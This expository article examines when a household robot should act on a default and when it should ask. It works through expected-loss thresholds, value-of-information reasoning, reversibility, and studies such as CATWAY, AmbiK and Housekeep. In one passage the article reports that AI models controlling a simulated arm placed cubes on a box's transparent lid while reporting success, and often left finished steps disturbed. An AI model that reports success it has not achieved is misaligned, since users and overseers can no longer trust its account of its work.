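# When a household robot should act on a default and when it should ask

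## What household commands leave open and what a guess or a question costs

A household robot does domestic work, such as fetching, tidying, laundry and simple cooking, in its users' homes. Users mostly instruct it in ordinary speech, which leaves out many details, such as which cupboard to use for "Put the dishes away", or which glass to use and how much to pour for "Pour me some milk". A command is underspecified if it leaves open something the robot must settle before it can act. The right way to settle it often depends on who is speaking. The robot can make the choice most people would expect, repeat what this user has chosen before, or ask. If it guesses wrong, the user loses time and occasionally a possession. Answering a question also takes time, and a robot that asks about every detail saves its owner very little work.

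The choice between acting on a default and asking arises only with commands that the robot is able and permitted to carry out. A robot should refuse an order to carry a piano upstairs or to give the dog a bar of chocolate, and refusals involve other considerations. In October 2026, Frandino reported for Reuters in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company was betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service, work that automation had previously struggled to do.

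### From a spoken command to a plan

Many recent robots plan with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, which the team developed for the domestic-robot competition RoboCup@Home. A speech recogniser turns the command into text. The language model receives this text along with a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 predefined skills, and it puts the skills it needs in order. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", it plans to move, search for the cup and grasp it. Separate software then carries out each skill and works out details such as where the gripper should close.

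A household robot's skills need specific arguments, which a command can leave out. The simulated robot in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among 116 skills of the form pick(apple) or place(sink), and none lets it place an object without naming where. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) makes the requirement explicit by representing each manipulation step as a skill, an object and a location. "Put the mug away" supplies the skill and the object but not the location. A human helper would hardly notice the omission, but a robot arm needs a location to move to, so some part of the system has to supply one. If the designers make no provision for this, the language model will usually fill in a plausible location, and the robot will be guessing even though nobody decided that it should. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and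 colleagues, 2025) points out that language models tend to assume what a user prefers instead of asking.

An older system, described in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), parsed "pour me some water" into the verb "pour" with labelled roles for the water and for a destination, which it marked with a question mark. The robot then listed the objects in view, tried each as the destination, and kept the version that a language model trained on recipes and cooking instructions scored highest. A cup scored higher than scissors, for example. The researchers reasoned that people omit what they think is obvious, so the most likely completion should be the one the speaker meant. In tests with one sensible completion among six, the method found it 70% of the time, against 15% for random choice. But the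 tests used only completions whose average plausibility ratings from people were clearly high or clearly low. The 70% figure therefore measures guessing only in the easier cases, where people largely agree.

### What the speaker leaves out

Whether a command is ambiguous depends on the room as well as the words. "Pick up the cup" becomes ambiguous when the kitchen has more than one cup. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen commands with unambiguous counterparts, defines an instruction as ambiguous if, in the given surroundings, at least one step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences.

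The detail that household commands most often leave out is probably a place, such as where the dishes go. A command can also leave unclear which object the user means. In an example from Ramrakhya and colleagues, the user says "Bring the cup" in a home with two red cups, a white one and two green ones. Or a command may not mention the tool the robot needs. Li and Porfirio (2026) observe in *Distill* that "Clean the spill" leaves open which of several cleaning supplies the robot should use. A user may well care whether it takes a mop or a rag.

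A missing amount is harder to notice in a plan, because "some milk" sounds complete. The feeding robot in *VoicePilot* (2024) takes small scoops unless the program controlling it selects large ones, so "feed me some blueberries" gets a small scoop. Manner is how the robot does a task once the object and place are fixed, such as whether it cooks eggs soft or hard, or adds a sauce slowly or all at once. Commands can also leave open the timing of a task, including the order of its steps. A robot asked to make cereal has to put either the cereal or the milk in the bowl first, and one of the simulated preferences in Patel and colleagues is about this order. A command can also suggest an order that the speaker does not care about. Li and Porfirio give the example of a nurse who asks for one errand "and then" another, though either order might do.

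A single command usually leaves several choices open. In the benchmark of Patel and colleagues, 16 simulated users have an average of 14.25 preferences each, and about 5.5 of these bear on any one breakfast task. Suppose, for illustration, that "prepare an omelet" leaves six choices open, and that the robot guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all six right only 53% of the time, so nearly half the breakfasts would have something wrong with them.

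Sorting the gaps in a command by what is missing helps a designer find them, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do about them. Ivanova and colleagues raise this objection to earlier classifications. A robot may need to ask about a place or an object, but whether it should ask doesn't depend on which of the two is missing. Where the answer could come from matters more.

### Convention, habit and preference

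A convention is a choice that most people in a community would expect, such as storing plates in a kitchen cupboard or washing vegetables before making a salad. A habit is a choice that this user or household makes regularly and that the robot has observed or been told about, such as keeping the blue mug on the desk. A preference is what this user wants where others may reasonably want something else, such as oat milk or iced tea. A default is the choice the robot makes when the user has not specified one. It is based on a convention or a habit, and either way it is an estimate of the user's preference that can be wrong. For example, somebody may have left the blue mug on the desk for a month because the cupboard was full.

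A robot has some reason to follow conventions, because speakers can rely on them. Ivanova and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, under which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A user who wants the vegetables unwashed knows that this is unusual and is responsible for saying so. If the user says nothing, that is evidence that they want the vegetables washed. Silence doesn't help the robot choose between a glass mug and a ceramic one, because neither is the conventional choice.

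Their collection labels 42.5% of its commands as matters of common sense, on which the robot usually shouldn't ask, and 42% as matters of human preference, on which it should always ask. The remaining 15.5% concern safety. The scheme excludes earlier interactions between the robot and the user by design. This makes it fairer for comparing methods, but it doesn't account for habit. In a real kitchen, asking which mug to use is sensible at first but becomes tiresome if the robot asks every morning.

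### What the robot can do about a gap

The robot has three basic responses. It can act on a default, ask a clarifying question before acting, or act and accept a correction, meaning anything the user says or does afterwards to fix a wrong choice. Chen and colleagues' system always acts on the most likely completion. Zhang and colleagues' system asks rather than guessing when the skill or the location is missing and the surroundings do not determine it, and it offers a short list of candidate answers. Neither policy accounts for how much a mistake or a question would cost, and knowing both costs makes it possible to say when each policy is right.

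Let p be the probability that the default is what the user wants. Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong default, including the trouble of fixing it and any lasting loss, and let c be the cost of asking a question. Both costs have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

If the robot acts, then with probability p the user loses nothing, and with probability 1 − p the user loses L. Over many such occasions acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c every time, and afterwards the robot does the right thing. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

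(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Asking and guessing have the same expected loss when the rate of wrong guesses is c/L. The illustrative figures below are in minutes and assume that a question takes a quarter of a minute.

| Case | L | c | Act if p exceeds | Break-even rate of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug put in the wrong place | 2 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1 in 8 |
| Wool jumper that hot water would ruin | 200 | 0.25 | 0.99875 | 1 in 800 |
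| Misplaced mug that the user notices at once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |

Suppose a robot's default is right 90% of the time. With the mug, acting on the default loses 0.2 minutes on average and asking takes 0.25, so the robot should act. With the jumper, acting loses 20 minutes on average and asking still takes 0.25, so it should ask, even though the default is just as likely to be right. Rearranging the formula gives L = c/(1 − p), the size of mistake above which the robot should ask. This threshold is 2.5 minutes for a default that is right 90% of the time and 25 minutes for one that is right 99% of the time.

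The bottom row describes acting and accepting a correction. The mug and the guess are the same as in the top row, but now the user is in the room, sees the mistake and says "no, on the desk" instead of hunting for the mug the next day. Being corrected this way makes L small. It doesn't help with the jumper, because the wool has already shrunk by the time the user notices. When L is no larger than c, the threshold is zero or below, so the robot should always guess rather than ask, however poor its guess. Always asking is right only when c is close to zero or L is very large.

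### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that the user answers. Suppose the user answers only a fraction a of the time, being asleep or on the telephone, and that the robot otherwise falls back on its default. The expected loss from asking is then c + (1 − a)(1 − p)L, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(aL). If half the questions go unanswered, the threshold drops from 0.875 to 0.75 for the mug, but only to 0.9975 for the jumper. If a question about the jumper went unanswered, though, a sensibly designed robot would leave it in the basket rather than fall back on the hot wash. A robot can often do the part of a job it is sure about and stop there, but the simple rule does not include that option.

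It also assumes that one answer resolves the ambiguity. With five cups to choose from, a robot that asks "Are you looking for a red cup?" may need a follow-up such as "Is it on the kitchen counter?", and the task that Ramrakhya and colleagues set their robot can take up to four rounds of questions. Two questions double c, which again lowers the mug's threshold to 0.75.

But an answer may be useful more than once. If the robot puts the same mug away on thirty evenings and remembers what the user said, it incurs c once and avoids the risk thirty times, so the threshold rises to 1 − c/(30L), or about 0.996. This assumes the user never complains about a misplaced mug. If the user corrects the first mistake and the robot remembers the correction, a wrong default incurs L only once, and the original threshold returns. Asking therefore has the greatest advantage over guessing when mistakes go unreported,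 and in those cases the robot also has the least evidence that it is making them.

Finally, the robot has to know the costs, which vary with the person and the time of day. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking with acting and being corrected, and likewise assumes that the user replies and that the costs are known. The form of the rule also depends on which questions are penalized. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) penalizes needless questions but not needed ones, which gives a threshold of L/(L + c) for an ambiguous command.

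### Where the rule comes from

This reasoning predates robots with language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to make calendar appointments. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate, from the text of an email, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

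Horvitz began by comparing only action and inaction. The user either has the goal or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utilities of acting and of not acting are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal. The lines cross at a threshold probability, p*, above which the program should act. Asking the user adds a third line. Asking typically has a higher utility than acting if the user does not have the goal, since an unwanted question annoys less than an unwanted appointment, and a lower utility if the user does. This creates two thresholds, and the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

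The household rule is a special case of the upper threshold. Suppose a right action has utility 0, a wrong action has utility −L, and a question has utility −c whether or not the guess was right. If p is the probability that the guess is right, asking and acting have equal expected utility when (1 − p)L = c, or p = 1 − c/L. The lower threshold drops out because the user's command already shows that they want the robot to do something. LookOut had to infer whether the user wanted its help at all.

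Horvitz also noted that the threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. It rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to act does more harm. Users of LookOut could set the utilities or set the thresholds directly. If the user didn't answer a question, the program waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then apologized and withdrew. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended this approach generally, as "doing less" but doing it correctly, and leaving the jumper in the basket is a household example.

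This reasoning applies the theory of the value of information, which Howard (1966) set out for decisions in general in *Information Value Theory*. Information is worth the improvement it brings to a decision, so its value depends on the stakes as well as on the uncertainty. A household robot that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, which a full and true answer would reduce to zero. The answer is therefore worth (1 − p)L, and the robot should ask when that exceeds c, which is the same inequality as before. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. A robot fetching one of six identical glasses may have no idea which one the user has in mind, but the answer is worth nothing because any of them would serve the user equally well.

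### Which quantity should carry the decision

Three views of when a robot should ask are all compatible with this arithmetic, but they differ over which quantity should matter most.

One view gives that role to L, and so to an action's risk and reversibility, meaning how fully and easily the earlier state can be restored. In the table, L is a hundred times as large for the ruined jumper as for the misplaced mug, while p can never exceed 1. A designer may also find it easier to list the actions that cannot be undone than to estimate how often a guess about a stranger's kitchen will be right. But L hardly varies across much of ordinary tidying. A mug, a plate and a paperback each take a couple of minutes to find again, so the same threshold applies to all of them, and the robot can only use p to decide which ones to ask about.

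On the view that the predictability of the default should decide whether a robot acts or asks, p is set by convention, as the share of people who would want the plates in the cupboard. A robot can have this figure before it has met anyone in the house. But if p is 0.95 across a community and each household keeps to its own arrangement, the errors all fall on one household in twenty, where the robot is wrong every time, rather than being spread evenly across households.

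For that twentieth household, the relevant p is close to zero, but the robot can't tell that from the convention. This leads to the view that the robot should decide based on what it knows about the user, with p as the probability that this person wants the default, given everything the robot has seen and heard in this home. Such knowledge can move p towards 0 or 1, so that the robot can avoid both bad guesses and repeated questions. In a new home, though, the robot can get this knowledge only by watching, asking and making mistakes.

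## The view that risk and reversibility should decide

The case for letting risk and reversibility decide is that a robot is often unsure what a user wants but can usually tell how hard a mistake would be to undo. On its first day in a new home, a robot knows almost nothing about the people who live there. It can still know that, whoever the owner is, someone can move a plate back from the wrong cupboard, but nobody can recover a letter once the recycling lorry has taken it.

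A statistical argument supports the same view. With the figures assumed earlier, a robot should wash a wool jumper on its default setting only if that default is wrong less than once in 800 times. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, it would need about 2,400 washes without a mistake, which would take fifteen years at three washes a week. For the misplaced mug, where the break-even rate is 1 in 8, 23 right guesses in a row are enough. So a household can supply enough evidence about p to justify acting on a guess when L is small, but not when L is very large.

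### What it takes to undo an action

| Action | How to undo it | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a plate | Carry it back, if anyone remembers where it was | The time someone spent looking for it |
| Opening | Close the cupboard again; nobody can unopen a letter or a tin | Freshness, privacy |
| Pouring | Return the milk to the carton, if the glass was clean | Whatever nobody wants to drink |
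| Mixing | Sort the cutlery by hand; nothing works for liquids | The separate ingredients |
| Washing | Let the thing dry | Size, colour, a note in a pocket |
| Cutting | Nothing | The whole loaf, though the pieces are still food |
| Discarding | Take it out of the bin before collection | Everything, after collection |

An action's grade for risk and reversibility depends on what the robot acts on and when, as well as on the type of action. Opening somebody's post is more serious than opening a cupboard, which is among the most harmless things a robot can do. A discarded item can be recovered for a few days, until the rubbish is collected, so throwing out the wrong thing is more serious on the morning of the collection than on the evening after it.

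The commands on which Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA roughly follow this scale. Of twenty commands in the category of household waste, ten are non-urgent requests to recycle or throw something away, such as "Toss the old box too", and for all ten the target response is a clarifying question. Eight others ask the robot to fetch or carry something, such as a pillow, and the robot should add these to its queue. Reversibility would explain the difference, but so might missing details, since most of the recycling commands don't say exactly where the recycling should go. The remaining two commands are urgent, and the robot should drop what it is doing. One of them is to get the bins to the kerb because the truck is already in the street. Waiting is also irreversible in that case, because the truck will not come back.

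Reversibility also depends on who is doing the undoing. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, studied simulated robots that learn by practising without anyone tidying up between attempts, so one unrecoverable mistake ends the practice. They distinguish five classes of irreversibility:

- An object ends up out of reach, as when a cube falls off a table (object-state).
- The robot damages itself, for example by burning out a motor (structural).
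- Two arms working together drop something into a gap that neither can reach (relational).
- A material changes for good, as when loose grains scatter too widely to collect (material).
- The robot takes steps in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before putting the contents in (semantic).

All five classes have household examples. A sock behind the washing machine belongs to the first and spilt flour to the fourth. Starting the dishwasher before loading the last pan belongs to the fifth, although the only loss is having to run a second cycle.

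In an experiment by Shaik and Venkataraman, a simulated arm learned to push objects around a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object lost rose from 10% to 95%. When the researchers added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but the arm lost none of them. A household can make discarding reversible in the same way by keeping a box for things the robot would otherwise throw out and having a person look through it once a month.

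They also tried a safety layer that took over when it predicted an unrecoverable fall. Its predictions were very accurate, but it prevented almost no falls when the targets were close to the edge, because the arm could not reach around a sliding cube to stop it. A robot should therefore consider whether it can undo an action before it starts to push or pour.

### One-sided reversibility

Some actions can be corrected in only one direction. The robot can add milk to a cup of coffee but can't take it out. It can boil an egg for longer, cut a thick slice in two, or follow a cool wash with a hot one, but it can't undo any of these. So if it doesn't know how much the user wants, it should start with less.

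How much less depends on the two costs. Let u be the cost of pouring one splash too few and o the cost of pouring one splash too many, and let F be the probability that the user already has enough. Another splash saves u with probability 1 − F and costs o with probability F. It is worth pouring while (1 − F)u exceeds F × o, so the robot should stop when

F = u/(u + o).

If pouring too much is as bad as pouring too little, the robot should pour the median amount, which half of all users would find too small. If too much is nine times as bad, F, the share of users who would want no more than the robot pours, should be 0.1, and the other nine in ten would want a top-up. This is the newsvendor problem from operations research, which shops face when they order stock that will spoil. The feeding robot in *VoicePilot* already errs toward too little by taking small scoops.

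Starting with less removes the need for a question only if adding more is easy. If the user has to say "more" four times, asking "How much milk?" would have interrupted them less. Doing less can also be the irreversible choice. A robot that isn't sure whether to refrigerate leftover soup can put it in the fridge and take it out later, but it can't undo leaving the soup on the counter all night.

### Testing an assumption first

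A robot can sometimes run a small trial instead of asking or guessing. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models control a simulated arm in 40 tabletop tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the robot had to sort cubes into boxes, one of which had a transparent lid. The models kept putting cubes on the lid and reporting success.

The researchers used failures like this to write a short set of instructions for the model, called LEAF-Lite. The first is "Probe before anything irreversible". The robot should use one or two commands to run a small, reversible test of the assumption behind an action before doing anything it cannot easily undo, such as letting go of an object or pushing something towards an edge. It might lower its closed gripper slowly, push a short distance, or lift something partway. An action that the task allows only once cannot be the test.

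With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 52.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 47.5% without them, and 90% within three attempts, compared with 75%. The instructions also include rechecking finished steps and changing approach after a failure, so the share of the gain due to probing is unknown.

A robot can test with its gripper whether a box has a lid, but not whether the owner wants to keep a letter. The closest it can come to testing a preference is to take a reversible first step that the user can see. It might lay the old letters on the table before binning them, or hold the jumper by the open washing machine for a moment while its owner is in the room. This takes the user less effort than answering a question, but it only works if somebody is watching.

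### Earlier work on asking about side effects

Well before robots planned with language models, researchers studied when a machine should ask before changing something. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes an environment, based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, that tests whether an agent avoids irreversible side effects on the way to its goal. The paper discusses penalizing irreversible actions as one remedy.

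Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent ask the user. Their example is a housekeeping robot whose user may mention a priceless vase but lacks the time or foresight to list everything else that matters. The robot sorts the home's features, such as doors, carpets and boxes, into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the last group alone until the user permits a change.

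Suppose the robot has to cross a room to turn off a switch. The shortest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving boxes that may hold something fragile. Asking about everything would be, in the researchers' words, "unbearably tedious", so the robot first rules out questions about features that no good plan would change. From the rest, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most value it could lose by asking that question instead of the best one. When the robot could close the door afterwards, the method preferred asking about the carpet to asking about leaving the door open, because closing the door takes only one more step and permission to leave it open is therefore worth little.

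*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that knows no safe plan at the start. The robot tries to find one, or to prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, the robot has two routes, both of which disturb the same object. A robot that asks about that object first needs 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for one that first asks about whatever the user is most likely to allow.

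Treating everything unknown as forbidden amounts to assuming that L is unlimited, which is too strict for ordinary housework. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that methods based on reversibility only help in tasks that don't require irreversible actions. Making an omelet requires breaking eggs, so a robot that asked before every irreversible step would ask about each egg. But a user who says "slice the loaf" has already ordered the irreversible part and left only the thickness undecided. L is then the difference between the wrong thickness and the right one, which is small even though slicing can't be undone.

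Considering risk can even make a question unnecessary. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested planners on commands that are ambiguous until the robot considers safety. If the robot must microwave food in either a metal bowl or a plastic one, it should use the plastic one without asking. If there is also a ceramic bowl, two of the choices are safe, and safety alone no longer determines which to use.

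### CATWAY and the price of each mistake

The most explicit recent version of this approach is CATWAY, which Derner published in November 2026. It assigns a command to one of four conditions. A clear command is feasible and permitted and has one admissible reading. An ambiguous one has several readings that lead to different actions. An infeasible command needs something that the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it. The robot can execute the command, ask about it or refuse, and each combination has a loss:

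| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a command must be either clear or ambiguous, and let π be the probability that it is clear. Executing it has an expected loss of 5(1 − π), because the loss is 5 if the command is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. Asking has an expected loss of π, because the loss is 1 if the command is clear and 0 if it is ambiguous. Executing is better when 5(1 − π) < π, which gives π > 5/6. If the command must instead be either clear or unsafe, executing has an expected loss of 20(1 − π) and asking has an expected loss of π + 2(1 − π), so the threshold rises to 18/19.

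The 5/6 threshold applies to π, the probability that a command has a single admissible reading, rather than to p. In a kitchen with three cupboards, "Put the plates away" has several admissible readings, so π may be close to zero, yet p may be 0.95 for the cupboard that already holds plates. A robot using CATWAY would ask, while one that compares p with 1 − c/L would put the plates away, if misplacing a plate is about as bad as misplacing a mug.

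To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the command ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these answers. Derner tested the system on 441 other household instructions, using three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY's mean loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when Derner gave the models the losses and asked for the best action, 0.82 when they wrote a plan directly, and 0.83 when they chose between executing, asking and refusing without being given the losses.

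CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, 96 for households and 46 for a factory cell and a delivery robot, even after a scripted user insisted. The simpler methods executed at most five in 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage did not come from avoiding unsafe actions. CATWAY also asked more questions and carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions at once, against 92% for the models that chose without knowing the losses. Whether that is an improvement depends on the owner accepting that a needless question is a fifth as bad as acting on an ambiguous command. When Derner raised the penalty for questions, doubling it for clear commands, CATWAY's mean loss rose to 0.43.

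The test covered only decisions about text. No robot carried out any of the plans, even in simulation, and Derner chose the losses. These losses don't vary with reversibility. Acting on an ambiguous command always carries a loss of 5, whether the robot might open the wrong juice or shred the wrong papers. Derner left out commands that only required a choice between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would pick one and act. Derner made this judgement about stakes by hand before the test began, but a robot could make it automatically if the losses were graded by the seriousness of the mistake. With a loss of 0.5 for a trivial mistake, the threshold for acting would fall from 5/6 to 1/3.

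### Objections

Moving an object can do harm even if the robot can put it back. The owner of a walking stick may need it during the night, before the robot returns it. A visitor may see what is in a drawer before the robot closes it, and someone who finds their desk rearranged may stop letting the robot into the study. Defenders of the view can answer that L includes all these harms. It does by definition, but this answer weakens their original argument that the robot can judge how bad a mistake would be without knowing the user. A robot can see that a drawer closes, but it can hardly tell from a camera image that the contents are private. Special rules for papers, medicines and bedrooms would cover many of these cases.

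Even when a mistake is easy to undo, someone has to undo it. The simulated residents in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) weigh the effort of moving an object back and sometimes leave it where the robot put it. Robots don't reliably undo their mistakes either. Xie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 disturbed a step it had already finished in 36% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in about half. The models restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those attempts. The LEAF-Lite instruction to recheck finished steps raised GPT-6.1-Sol's restoration rate from 25% to 60%. For a robot without such checks, a realistic L for "reversible" actions should include the chance that nobody reverses them.

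Robots may also be poor judges of reversibility. Shaik and Venkataraman showed camera images to Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that handles pictures and text, and asked whether the robot could still recover. Its answers were barely better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features did very well, so those features contained the information, but such classifiers failed on different kinds of tasks. These results are weaker evidence against a household robot than they seem, because deciding from a picture whether an arm can still reach a sliding cube is much harder than knowing that shredded paper stays shredded, and current models are far more capable than Qwen2-VL.

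The robot has a harder time knowing what an object is worth to its owner. Zhang, Durfee and Singh point out that users may wrongly assume the robot understands the value of a vase, and that only the user knows what is in the boxes. A birthday card from someone who has since died looks much like junk mail. The best reply is that the robot can be cautious about whole categories of action, such as discarding, which it can recognize even when it can't recognize a keepsake. But asking about thirty scraps a day, at 15 seconds each, would take seven and a half minutes of the owner's time. Putting the scraps in a box that someone looks through once a month would take less time.

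Small mistakes and small risks can also add up. A hundred unreported misplacements of the same mug are as bad as one ruined jumper. A robot that discards one doubtful item a day and is right 99.9% of the time has a 31% chance of at least one wrong disposal within a year. Judging one action at a time misses both effects, so the robot has to add up expected losses over the whole period.

Finally, low risk doesn't make a default right. Suppose a robot has twenty clean things to put away and could easily move any of them again later. Reversibility is a good reason not to ask twenty questions, but it doesn't help the robot choose a cupboard.

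## The view that the predictability of the default should decide

On this view, a robot should act on the default where people agree, as when nearly everyone would choose the same cupboard, and ask where they differ. People leave details out of instructions when they expect the listener to supply them, which they can expect because most listeners would supply the same ones. The robot would ask few questions, since most details of a chore are too obvious to mention, and it would ask them where a guess is little better than chance. It could also follow this policy on its first day in a home.

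### What a robot can infer from an omission

Ivanova and colleagues base their version of this argument on Grice's maxims, which include being truthful, relevant and clear. The maxim that matters most for household commands is to say only as much as the listener needs. A user who asks for toast in a kitchen with a toaster doesn't mention the toaster, because the listener will think of it anyway. By the same maxim, a user who wants the bread done under the grill should say so.

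A short calculation shows how much an omission can add to the robot's confidence. Let q be the share of users who want the conventional choice, and let s be the probability that a user who wants something else says so. If users who want the conventional choice don't mention it, the probability that a silent user wants it is

p = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − s)).

Suppose 95% of users want their vegetables washed and four in five of the others would tell the robot they don't. If a user says nothing, p then rises from 0.95 to 0.99. If four in five dissenters always spoke up, silence would raise p to 0.88 for a convention that only 60% of people follow, which is just enough for the robot to put away a mug without asking at the costs assumed earlier. But people speak up only when they know their wish is unusual, and a wish that 40% of people share won't seem unusual.

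### AmbiK's rule for each type of gap

AmbiK applies this reasoning to pairs of kitchen commands that differ in one detail, such as a request for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and one for coffee in "a mug" when the kitchen has two mugs. Ivanova and colleagues sort the incomplete commands by the kind of knowledge needed to clarify them.

| Type | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Which of two mugs to use for coffee | Always ask |
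| Common sense | What to toast the bread with | Ask about as rarely as a person would |
| Safety | Which plate to use for chicken wings in the microwave | Ask rarely, though an obvious question is more acceptable here |

Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of people's spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person was following another's instructions. But their scoring is stricter than their rule. It counts every question about safety as a mistake, as it does for common sense, so a robot gets no credit for checking whether a plate can go in the microwave.

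Because AmbiK includes no history with the user, it treats "Put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous whenever the kitchen has several cups, even if the user has just asked for the ceramic one. It also assumes that the user has exactly one answer in mind, but real users would often be happy with any of several, as when they ask for "something sweet".

Assuming that there is a single right answer makes "always ask" look better than it is. Two people may usually reach for different mugs without minding which one the robot brings. Users' different choices don't justify a question unless the users also care about the answer.

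Three members of the AmbiK team checked the labels and agreed on more than 95% of them. This shows that three researchers can apply the categories consistently, but finding out whether users agree about the choices labelled as common sense requires asking them.

### How far people agree about places

In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 people where household objects belong. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's furniture and appliances into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might turn up in an untidy one, and implausible places. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

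The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if people agree completely and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means values between 0.2 and 0.6. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, but little about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different households keep in cabinets, on shelves, on the counter or in the fridge.

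Even these figures overstate agreement, because Kant and colleagues kept only the eight of every ten annotations that agreed most with each other before computing them. If eight people put the cereal in a cabinet and two leave it on the counter, dropping those two raises agreement from 80% to 100%. The benchmark also counts a placement as correct when more than half of the annotators chose it, so a robot could get a perfect score with placements that almost half of them would not have made.

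People seem to agree less when they have to choose a single place for each object. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people drag the same objects into the available places in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. For each pair of participants, the researchers divided the number of placements the two shared by the number of different placements they made between them. The average was 0.27 (0.33 for the kitchen and 0.22 for the living room). If two people place the same n objects and agree on k, this measure equals k/(2n − k), so an average of 0.27 means that two people typically put only about 43% of the objects in the same place.

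The participants were arranging a stranger's room, and many might have been content with somebody else's layout. Still, the result suggests that common sense helps a robot less than its designers might hope. Fashae and colleagues describe common sense as a filter. It rules out putting milk on the bookshelf but doesn't determine which shelf of the fridge to use. Participants who reported following common sense more closely were not significantly more satisfied with their layouts, but satisfaction rose with practicality, everyday routine and keeping related things together.

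### Placement rigidity

Because agreement varies so much between objects, a robot could decide for each one how far to trust the convention. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PerSim, a system that does this when a robot is looking for something. They asked 200 people about 15 objects, including which rooms they keep each one in and how fixed its place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). An object's average score on this scale is its placement rigidity, ρ.

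PerSim has two estimates of the probability that an object is in a particular room. One, P_pop, is the same for everybody. The other, P_user, depends on the resident's scores on a short personality questionnaire. The robot mixes them:

P = α × P_user + (1 − α) × P_pop, where α = (4.3 − ρ)/(4.3 − 3.8), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

For an object with a rigidity of 4.3 or more, α is 0 and the robot relies entirely on the population. At 3.8 or less, α is 1 and the robot relies entirely on the personal estimate. At 4.05, it gives the two equal weight. Li and colleagues compared the estimates on simulated households generated by a language model trained on the survey answers.

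| Rigidity | Objects | Right room, population estimate | Right room, personal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 or more | Toothbrush, dish soap, pillow, blanket | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Between 3.8 and 4.3 | Mug, plate, keys, laptop, wallet, charger, backpack, rag | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| 3.8 or less | Phone, water bottle, notebook | 47.8% | 61.0% |

The participants also compared the personal prediction with the population estimate without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the population estimate in most comparisons, but they chose the personal prediction more often for objects with the least fixed places (36.3%) than for those with the most fixed places (28.4%).

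These results are about finding objects, which is a different problem from putting them away. A robot that looks for a phone in the wrong room discovers its mistake and tries the next room, but if it puts the phone in the wrong room, the owner has to discover the mistake. People also don't always want things put where they tend to turn up. For example, Li and colleagues mention phones that slip between couch cushions, where owners wouldn't want a robot to put them.

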